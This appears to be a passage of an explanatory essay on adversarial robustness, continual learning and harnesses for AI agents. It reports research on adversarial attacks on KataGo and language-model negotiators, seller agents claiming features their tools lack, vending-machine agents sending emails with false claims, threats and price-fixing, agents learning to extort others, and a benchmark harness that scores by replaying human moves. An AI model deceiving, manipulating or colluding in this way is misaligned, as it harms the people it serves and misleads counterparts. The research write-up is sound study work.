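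With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and average zero. If two of them switch to always showing heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them in half of the rounds and pays 2 points each time, so it loses 1 point per round on average. Equilibrium means only that no player can gain by changing its policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this also protects the other player, who can lose only what the first gains. With three players, a change by one opponent can make a player lose points to the third, even if the opponent that changed gains nothing.

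Mixed motives cause another problem, because a game can have several equilibria, and agents that learn different ones can fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends want to travel on the same ferry, and their agents book separately. Both booking the morning crossing is an equilibrium, and so is both booking the evening one. If one agent has learned to book mornings and the other evenings, each follows an equilibrium policy, but the friends travel apart. Most markets involve mixed motives, since a buyer and a seller both gain from a deal but disagree about the price.

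### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unexploitable policy exists, but nobody can compute it because Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Self-play training might still come close to it. KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The attackers could query its network but not read its weights. They learned by playing against KataGo instead of themselves, so training rewarded them for finding its mistakes. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing while it was behind on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

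The team then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo's strength depends on its visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, but the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original at that setting, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker still won 72% when the original KataGo used 10 million visits.

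Yet the attackers lose to amateurs, because they are good only at reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. The ring attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that resembled the attack, and the program learned to defend against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

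| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
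| The same nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer experiment suggests that the vulnerability does not come from KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board. During the nine rounds, the defender learned to beat each attacker it practised against, but did not learn to defend against ring attacks in general. The later ring attacks differ from the earlier ones in ways that people find trivial, and a novice can learn to defend against them.

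More search did help the defender, cutting the separately trained attacker's win rate from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Attacks also took a lot of computing to find, since training the attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

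An opponent can steer a frozen policy away from situations that resemble its training, which is the important point for premise 3. The positions that opponents steered KataGo into would almost never arise in normal play, so they barely affected its average results. A booking agent may be easier to study than KataGo in one respect, because a seller can often rent the same model and practise on it.

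Trained attackers can exploit language models too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model practised a negotiation game against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. During training, the smaller model's reward rose and the larger model's fell, partly because the larger model accepted misleading proposals. Another opponent, which the researchers had trained to reciprocate cooperation, resisted exploitation, and the best response to it was to cooperate.

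### Markets run by language models

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers look for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses. They can search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay. A customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but gets no value if a requested item or feature is missing.

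Several models brought customers' total gain close to the best possible when the system gave them the three most suitable businesses. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time across models and types of business. A restaurant could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices. No restaurant tried this, because Bansal and colleagues kept the market static and neither side learned from earlier sales. The models tested are also well behind current ones. The experiment shows a bias that adaptive sellers could exploit, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain.

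*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which sellers adapt. On each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, ten real data-collection tools competed to answer 360 questions. The team ran every tool beforehand, so it knew which questions each one could answer. Buyers saw only a short description of each tool. Before each of 19 rounds, a seller agent saw its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and could then rewrite its own tool's description. The agent's only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often.

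With each of five models, sellers began to claim more features. With four of the models, sellers exaggerated only mildly, and buyers' success never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level. It ended higher in 11 of the 16 markets with these four models, because longer lists of features helped buyers identify the good tools. But sellers based on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another and claimed features their tools lacked, until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then picked the first tool on the list in 61% to 79% of cases. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random, and their success on Instagram questions fell from 77% to 40%.

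The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not change during the experiment, and neither did the tools, so all of the decline came from how the sellers responded to the buyers' choices. The experiment may overstate the danger in real markets, because each question began a new session and buyers had no record of which tools had failed them before. Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned also kept the exaggeration mild, though vendors have little reason to include it.

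How well an agent does alone can also be a poor guide to how it will do among competitors. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied simulations in which typically four models each run a vending-machine business for a year, serving the same customers. The 12 models with results in both settings made an average profit of $1,447 in competition and $3,076 alone, and profits tended to fall the most for the strongest models. Some drop is inevitable when businesses share customers, so the gap doesn't measure bad decisions. The emails between agents are better evidence of adaptation. About 13% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or price-fixing, and the odds of such an email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent one.

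The other agent's ability mattered even in a friendlier market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals in the run whose deals were honored. In parallel runs, where the median price was $12, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. People represented by Haiku rated their deals as fair as people represented by Opus did.

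### Whether self-play and varied partners teach robustness

The evidence partly supports having an agent practise against other adaptive agents before release. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used self-play to train a program for three-player Liar's Poker, and trained separate opponents to exploit it at different stages. These opponents won about 1 unit per round against early versions of the program and about 0.25 against later ones.

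Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a player who favours rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. A learner that always trains against its latest version may therefore never settle. If it instead trains against a mixture of all its past versions, the mixture approaches a third of each move, which is the equilibrium. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this method, called fictitious self-play, wastes many games on weak opponents. For this reason, developers often favour past versions that still win when choosing opponents, as OpenAI Five's developers did.

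A more elaborate method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones and adds it to the collection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared PSRO and other two-player methods with training against a fixed opponent. Nearly all policies trained with two learning players were harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time, as also happened in Go.

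In cooperative games, how well an agent works with new partners depends heavily on the variety of partners it trained with. *PopGen* (2026) trains an agent with a generated population of partners that behave in distinct ways. It reports that larger populations raised the agent's reward with its worst unseen partner, even when the total amount of training was fixed. Agents trained by self-play scored zero with their worst partners in two games, including the cooking game Overcooked. So did agents trained with partners taken from different stages of learning, which suggests that a population can be large without being varied in the ways that matter.

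Training with varied partners also teaches an agent to adapt, which creates a new weakness. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and respond well to it. They also learned to cooperate with each other, whereas agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting.

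The team then froze an agent that had learned to adapt to the fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making its best response to cooperate more than the new agent did. Pricing software could do the same to a booking agent by rewarding small concessions and punishing refusals until the agent accepts a bad price as the best on offer. In-context adaptation helps an agent against opponents that don't plan for it, but lets an opponent that does plan for it steer the agent.

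When both sides could extort and both kept learning, they moved towards cooperation. This does not necessarily favour agents that keep updating their weights after release, because learning opponents can also be exploited. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to influence how their opponents' policies changed during training, and exploited them in all three games tested. Opponents that started out less cooperative took longer to win over, because the exploiting agent first had to reward them for cooperating.

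## Updating an agent's weights after deployment

A booking agent buys a ferry crossing without a cabin because the company has moved cabin selection to a page after payment, and the traveller complains. An agent with frozen weights can act on the complaint only while the text stays in its input. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) notes that retrying leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent is just as likely to make the same mistake in its next session. Continual learning would change the weights, so the next booking would start from a corrected policy.

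### What counts as continual learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. To make "stop" exact, they start from a basis, which is a set of fixed policies. For a neural network, the basis could contain one policy for every possible setting of the weights. A learning rule σ picks a policy from the basis after each history *h*, and the agent λ acts on it:

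λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*).

The agent has stopped learning if, after some history *h*, it behaves like a single policy *b* from the basis whatever happens next:

λ(*hh*′) = *b*(*hh*′) for every possible continuation *h*′.

A continual learning agent never stops learning. In one example, an agent moves around a small grid whose walls and rewards switch among ten versions. The chance of a switch is 0.1% at each step, and nothing on the grid shows which version is active. An agent that kept correcting its estimates at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose corrections shrank to zero.

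Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. If the basis consists of weight settings, a frozen language model stopped learning when it was released. If it consists of policies that respond only to the current page, the same model never stops learning, because it keeps switching among those policies as its history changes. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence but argue that the choice of basis is rarely arbitrary in practice, because designers commit to a network size and a way of adjusting the network. Weight settings are the natural basis for a question about deployment.

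Behdin and colleagues describe the usual practice as train-then-fix, in which a released agent learns nothing until its performance has dropped enough to require retraining. Suppose developers retrain a booking agent every 90 days, and a ferry company redesigns its site on a random day in between. The agent then works from outdated rules for 45 days on average. An agent that learned from its own bookings, made ten a day and needed 20 to adjust would be out of date for two days. However, periodic retraining lets developers choose the data and test the new version before any customer uses it.

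### The big world hypothesis

Changing websites are one reason to keep learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more ambitious argument, which would hold even if no website ever changed. Javed presented it in a seminar in March 2023, which Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarizes: for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, the two set out reasoning that comes to this:

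1. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents.
2. An agent therefore can't represent the best policy for the whole world and has to approximate, often badly.
3. An approximation works best when it is tuned to the part of the world the agent is in.
4. The agent keeps moving into other parts.

The approximation therefore has to keep changing.

In a hypothetical example, an agent can store the rules of only 100 out of 10,000 travel sites, and the rules never change. Its traveller uses 20 sites one season and a different 20 the next. If the agent stores the rules of a fixed, random 100 sites, it will have the rules for an average of 0.2 of the 20 sites each season. An agent that replaces old rules with new ones can have the rules for all 20 soon after the traveller first needs them.

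The example favors the hypothesis because it assumes that visits are spread evenly across sites. If visits instead followed the power law with exponent 1.5 used earlier for tasks, the 100 most popular sites would receive about 93% of them, and a frozen agent that knew those sites would have little left to learn. Premise 1 can be true of the world as a whole even if a large model can easily store what it needs for the tasks customers pay for.

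Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, make the argument more precise. They write *U*ₜ for everything the agent retains at time *t* and *X*ₜ for its latest observation, and they limit how much information about the past *U*ₜ can hold. The agent's long-run prediction error is then the average over time of two terms:

*I*(future; *U*ₜ | *U*ₜ₊₁, *X*ₜ₊₁) + *I*(future; *X*ₜ | *U*ₜ).

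Here *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) is the information that *B* gives about *A* beyond what *C* already gives. The first term is forgetting, meaning useful information the agent had but lost. The second is implasticity, meaning useful information the agent observed but didn't keep. Only information about the future counts, so forgetting a site that the traveller will never visit again doesn't add to the error. An agent that never updates *U* can't forget, so its whole error is implasticity.

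Kumar and colleagues also describe a case in which premise 3 fails. If every part of the past is equally informative about the future, a small agent gains nothing by replacing old information with new, so it may as well stop learning.

More importantly for the case for updating weights, the big world hypothesis implies that something in the agent must keep changing, but not necessarily the weights. *U*ₜ covers everything the agent retains, which would include a text file of notes.

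### An agent inside its world

A natural objection is that models keep growing. If an agent is too small for its world today, developers can build a bigger one.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a setting in which the environment is larger than any agent in it. They treat the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which simple local rules determine each cell's next colour. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so it can contain an agent of any finite size. But the grid is infinite, and the agent occupies only a finite patch of it. They prove that an agent of any size therefore faces a partially observable problem with infinitely many states.

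They also propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. In their experiments, it is the amount by which continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning does worse by this measure, which is to be expected because the measure scores learning itself, whereas a booking agent's customers reward it for bookings. The experiments are more interesting for what they suggest about networks. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind used in today's agents, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear ones, which can only add and scale their inputs, sustained more of it as they grew.

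*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes Javed and Sutton's more practical reply to the objection. The computing power that makes larger models possible also makes the world more complex. Better booking agents, for instance, would give airlines a reason to buy better pricing software. The outcome then depends on whether model size or the world's complexity grows faster. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), a theoretical study of decision-makers with limited memory, finds that their losses shrink to zero if memory grows faster than the world's complexity. If it doesn't, they ignore almost all of the world's possible states, and under some conditions they perform worse as both grow.

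Larger models should still help in a big world. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the lowest achievable error in such a world should fall in proportion to 1/*c*^*k*, where *c* is the agent's capacity. With *k* = 1, ten times the capacity cuts this error to a tenth, no matter how large the agent already is.

The opposing view is that sufficiently broad training teaches an agent what matters about the world once and for all. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* connects this view to the "platonic representation hypothesis" of 2024. If that is right, varied enough training would converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent could start work immediately. But an agent that knew perfectly how ferry companies operate in March still wouldn't know which page of its website one of them will use for cabins in June. It would have to find out, perhaps just by reading the site.

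The interviewers at Sequoia Capital brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulations, find where they differ from real roads and correct them by hand. He wants the agent to learn and correct its own simulator. Waymo's response to its closed-lane incidents fits his description, but it also shows why a company might want people to check the corrections.

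### Forgetting

Developers can already update a model after every conversation. Javed says these updates are destructive because a single new example can damage much of what the model knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training an agent on a new task can damage its older abilities because different abilities share weights. Suppose a network scores pages as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 on every booking page and *x*₂ is 1 only on ferry pages. Training on airlines has produced *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, so every page scores 1, which is right for airlines. The agent is then trained to score ferry pages 0. The gradient is equal for both weights, so training lowers them together until *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = −0.5. Ferry pages now score 0, but airline pages score 0.5, even though their correct score is still 1.

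Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own learned step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. If *w*₁ moved a hundredth as fast as *w*₂ in the example, training would end near *w*₁ = 0.99 and *w*₂ = −0.99, and airline pages would still score almost 1. The difficulty is in learning which weights to protect. Javed says developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch rather than apply the method to an existing one, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this, so they have a commercial interest in sounding confident about it.

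The older remedy is replay, which the Atari players also used. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. Agents using two of the three learning methods showed signs of forgetting after a task switch. The third method draws on a store of past experience, and its agents kept their skills as long as the store held enough old samples. A booking agent that learned for years would need an ever larger store or a good way to choose what to discard.

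How much agents forget from earlier training varies a great deal between settings. TimeWarp's web agents got worse at one site design after training on another. But Xi and colleagues trained language-model agents in five environments, one after another, and these agents ended up about as good as agents trained on all five together.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the opposite failure to forgetting and attributes it to changes left over from earlier learning. An agent can avoid forgetting entirely by never updating its weights, but it then loses all plasticity.

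Sutton's explanation is that a network begins with random weights, which give it a variety of features to build on, and ordinary training uses that variety up. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others published a remedy in *Nature* called continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units. Each unit *i* in the network has a running score for its usefulness:

*u*ᵢ ← η*u*ᵢ + (1 − η) *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.

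Here *a*ᵢ measures how much the unit's output varies from one input to another, *w*ᵢ measures the strength of its outgoing connections, and η, a number just below 1, determines how slowly the score changes. A unit scores low if its output is nearly constant or barely affects later layers. After each training step, the algorithm replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it has no effect on the output, as in the surgery on OpenAI Five. The algorithm exempts new units from replacement for a while so that they have time to learn. After that, it can replace them if they score low.

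In one recent version, the algorithm replaces 0.005% of eligible units per step. In a layer of 2,048 units, that is about one unit every ten steps.

*Forager* (2026), which presents a small test world for continual learners, finds that agents lose plasticity and that existing remedies can help. Better state construction, meaning a better internal summary of what the agent had observed so far, helped most. In a version of the world with an endless supply of new tasks, current agents still showed clear limitations.

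### Banyan and the cost of varied training

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, found that training an agent on a broad range of tasks before release can hinder its continued learning afterwards.

The test world, Banyan, is a six-by-six grid. The agent has to make a named goal object by carrying objects around, transforming them and putting them next to each other to make new ones. It isn't told the recipe, and a wrong combination can use up something it needs and end the attempt. The researchers can vary the layout of the walls, the objects in a recipe, and the recipe's structure (which steps depend on which). The rules for combining objects stay the same.

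In the first experiments, agents trained on one set of tasks for 100 million steps and then on a second, new set for another 100 million. Success dropped sharply at the switch when the first set had little variety, but the drop shrank towards zero as the researchers added layouts, objects or recipe structures. Adding recipe structures also improved how well the agents did on the first set after training on the second, while adding layouts or objects had no visible effect on this. Results were similar in a second test world, where the agent pushes objects with continuous movements, though success there still dropped by about 50 percentage points at the switch even with the most varied training.

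The researchers then trained agents on ten sets in a row, again for 100 million steps per set. Each set combined *n* recipes with *n* layouts.

| *n* | Combinations per set | Average steps per combination | Success at the end of the tenth set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 390,000 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 98,000 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 24,000 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 6,100 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 1,500 | 0.81 |

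With *n* = 16, the agents' success kept rising, from 0.69 at the end of the first set to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With *n* = 256, they began each new set about as well as they had finished the last, but then hardly improved. Their success was 0.79 at the end of the third set and 0.81 at the end of the tenth. Yet their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the same sequence, without further practice on it.

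The fixed training budget is probably part of the explanation, because agents with the most varied sets had far less practice on each combination, but it can't be all of it. At the end of the sequence, the same network succeeded on 93% of attempts at the first set and 81% at the tenth, even though it had practised both equally and the tenth much more recently. Seth and colleagues suggest that later training refined what all the sets had in common at the expense of what was specific to each new one. They suspect a primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns afterwards. Something similar may have happened in the parking study, where cars that started with parallel parking did worse at the tasks that followed.

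None of the standard remedies restored steady improvement at high diversity. The researchers tried:

- continual backpropagation, as described above;
- replay, with 20% extra training on an earlier set after each new one;
- a separate output layer for each set, on top of a shared network. Success fell to about 0.1 at every switch, because each new layer had to start from nothing, and the improvement on the first set disappeared.

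Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer didn't help, nor did making the layers several times as wide. The plateau also appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation with millions of generated tasks.

These experiments used small networks in simple environments. The widest layers had 8,192 units, and most results come from three runs. The researchers changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might work. They acknowledge that models with trillions of weights could behave differently. Language models also begin with pretraining, which none of these agents had.

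The amount of practice between changes also matters. If a booking takes 50 steps, 100 million steps between changes amount to two million bookings. An agent that got only a few hundred would have little time to improve, so starting near its previous level would help it more than being able to reach a higher level eventually. Banyan's result on single shifts, which favours varied training, may therefore be the more relevant one for most deployed agents. The plateau would matter most for an agent that learned from very many users at once.

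### Learning without resets

Training usually consists of episodes, and the environment returns to its starting state after each one. An agent that learned on the job would have to learn without these resets. On a real site, for example, a duplicate booking stays in the system until somebody cancels it.

Simply letting training continue doesn't work well. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a simulated robot that trained without resets failed to learn to catch a ball in a cup when the ball started below the cup, even though the robot could do no lasting damage. It succeeded when it also learned a second policy that returned the ball to the start. Later researchers made training continuous but still aimed to produce a conventional finished policy. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) distinguishes this approach from lifelong learning, because the agent trains with few resets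 but the researchers judge the finished policy on ordinary episodes.

Full resets may be impossible for agents that use phones and websites. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) explains that fully restoring a phone takes several minutes and that nobody can undo changes to the outside world, such as a post on social media. Its training therefore only returns to the home screen after each episode, and the agent must cope with leftover files. Occasional full resets are still necessary because accumulated changes can leave tasks already half done.

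Practice without resets can improve an agent's later work. *CRONOS* (2026) compared robot policies trained on separate episodes with policies trained on several tasks in the same scene without a reset. Each policy then attempted four tasks in a row. Both groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, policies built on one model succeeded 40% of the time after continuous training and 26% after episodic training. For policies built on another model, the rates were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, the success rate after continuous training was nearly double the rate after episodic training for the first model, and triple for the second.

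Similar work on language-model agents is very recent. In *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Voss (2026) describes "No Reset", a study by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two established benchmarks, one of them for software engineering, into sequences in which conversation history, files and the results of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old material and errors accumulated. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Voss reports no scores, so the size of either effect is unclear.

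The state an agent carries over from earlier work can also be useful. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset an agent's working environment partway through long data-analysis jobs. This helped when the agent had been doing badly and hurt when it had been doing well. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a job than early on, which gave them fewer chances to notice an old mistake. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), research agents that kept their state from earlier tasks reached valid solutions sooner, but their final results weren't consistently better.

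Most of these methods freeze the agent's weights after training. In Chen (2026), training alternates between solving a task and updating the agent's written context, so that after release the context can keep improving while the weights stay fixed. Full continual learning is harder. Meinert and colleagues, most of whom work at the company FractalBrain, want an agent that updates its weights throughout a single lifetime, without resets or being told when a task has changed. They list ten properties such an agent should have and know of no published test in which a single agent showed all ten.

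### Products that learn from use

A few products already update weights from use. Javed names two from the code editor company Cursor: Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer, its coding model. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then makes one update to the shared model. The large batch limits forgetting because no single odd example can move the weights very far.

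Code suggestions suit this approach well because programmers accept or reject each one within seconds, which produces plenty of reward data. Feedback on travel booking is scarcer and slower, since a traveller may book only twice a year and not discover a mistake, such as a missing cabin, until weeks later.

Pooling also means that nobody can teach the model anything personal. Javed wants to teach his own copy, and objects that with a shared model he would have to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, a shared model that never settled on one way of behaving could still be a continual learner. In practice, gathering data and releasing updated versions is close to very frequent retraining.

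When an interviewer asked whether the obstacle was really infrastructure and data privacy, Javed called it an algorithmic gap, pointing to the damage that naive updates do. Better algorithms would still leave some practical problems. A separate copy of the weights for each customer costs far more to store and run than a shared model. Safety tests apply only to the version developers evaluated, and a learning agent soon differs from that version. As the experiments with adaptive opponents showed, an agent that learns from the other side can also end up learning what the other side wants it to learn.

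### Whether this is the main bottleneck

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is the main thing limiting AI's usefulness at work. He thinks people are useful employees mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, rather than because of raw intelligence. A model that starts every session at the same level can't replace them, however capable it is on the first day. Sutton goes further and finds it strange that anyone expects expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

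One reply is that the necessary learning can happen outside the weights. An interviewer at Sequoia Capital proposed keeping skills that everybody needs in the weights and whatever is specific to one user in the context. Javed agrees that context has a role but thinks some changes are too fundamental for it to handle. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains have to replace an assumption that had been true for decades and that all their other habits of movement relied on.

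Few changes to a booking site require an agent to learn new skills. If the site moves its cabins to another page, an agent that can already read and click only needs to learn where they are.

The past year's progress also counts against the strongest version of Patel's claim. Developers greatly raised scores on the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 by releasing new models with frozen weights and changing their harnesses. But the Remote Labor Index leaves out work with clients and teams, where months of accumulated experience should matter most, so it can't measure whether an agent would become a better colleague over its first six months.

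## Structure added at deployment

If the ferry company moves cabin selection to a page after payment, one sentence in a text file can correct the booking agent: "This company sells cabins after payment." The harness adds the sentence to the model's input before the next booking, without changing the weights. According to premise 4, this kind of structure handles novelty and change better than further training does.

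Whether that is true depends on who writes the structure, because each kind relies on a different assumption about the environment.

| Kind of structure | Example for the booking agent | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures and checks that people write for a task | Steps for booking a cabin | The author foresaw this kind of task | The agent follows steps that don't fit |
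| General tools and memory | A browser and a file for notes | The agent can work out how to use them and find the right note | The tool goes unused, or an irrelevant note distracts the agent |
| Notes and skills that the agent writes | A saved routine for this ferry site | What worked before will work again, and the agent understood why it worked | The agent repeats an outdated or mistaken routine |

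Some hand-written rules, such as a spending limit on the traveller's card, are safer than they appear in the table. They restrict the agent instead of guiding it, so they still work after a redesign.

### Procedures that people write

The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses by hand around three of the public puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. Scores varied widely across games. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

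The foundation concluded that such harnesses do well on games their designers have seen, but that this success doesn't carry over to other games. The two examples only weakly support this conclusion, because neither game is among the three that the foundation lists as the researchers' targets. A strategy may therefore transfer to some new games, but a developer can't rely on it. The foundation also published an extreme case, a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

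Hand-written procedures have worked much better when the author knew the kind of task in advance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested "skills", folders of written instructions that sometimes also contain scripts, templates or worked examples. Contributors supplied skills for 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Each skill had to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The team ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, with and without the skills.

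Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On one task, detecting intruders on a computer network, the success rate rose from 0% to 81.5%.

The average probably overstates how much skills help in general, because reviewers had rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and each agent had the right skills for its task installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that real agents choose from whatever skill library is installed and often carry memory from earlier work. It describes a benchmark that varies both conditions, but the paper's first version reports no results.

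Skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared attempts at these tasks and found skills that called for needlessly heavy methods, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or directed it to software it couldn't debug. Each of these skills described one correct procedure without specifying when it applied or what to do if it failed. The most comprehensively documented skills raised success by only 0.7 points, while compact ones raised it by 19.0.

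Agents were bad at writing such skills for themselves. In three of the combinations, the agent first wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. It did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills, while the human-supplied skills raised its success by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The agents wrote some skills that were confidently wrong and left others unused. Because they wrote the skills before attempting the task, the result doesn't apply to skills learned from experience.

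### The same model in different harnesses

SkillsBench includes three models that Li and colleagues ran in two harnesses each. One harness was OpenHands, which is open-source and works with many models, and the other came from the model's own developer. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 |
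| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 |

Without skills, the choice of harness changed success by at most five points. With skills, it changed success by about eight points for Claude and Gemini, and by less than one for GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues report that agents reliably use their skills in some harnesses, while in others they may acknowledge a skill and then not use it.

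All of these are full-featured harnesses. A comparison on ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing a minimal harness against an elaborate one. GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort when its harness preserved more of its history. That change included no strategy for any game, so unlike the hand-built harnesses, it didn't require anyone to anticipate the games.

More elaborate memory isn't always better. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests agents on sequences of tasks, such as database queries and epidemic forecasts, in which they have to discover hidden regularities and use them later. Agents often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Simply keeping earlier tasks in the input worked better than dedicated memory systems. But a long enough record won't fit in the input, so an agent that works for months needs some way to condense it.

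### From finished tasks to stored procedures

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) is one such method. As Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) describe it in *SkillShift-Bench*, it turns an agent's past successes into text that the agent can consult later. For the booking agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent books a cabin from Kiel to Oslo for 6 March, and the harness keeps the record of the attempt.
2. A language model reads the successful records and looks for sequences of steps that recur.
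3. It replaces the particulars with placeholders, so "Kiel to Oslo" becomes {route} and "6 March" becomes {date}.
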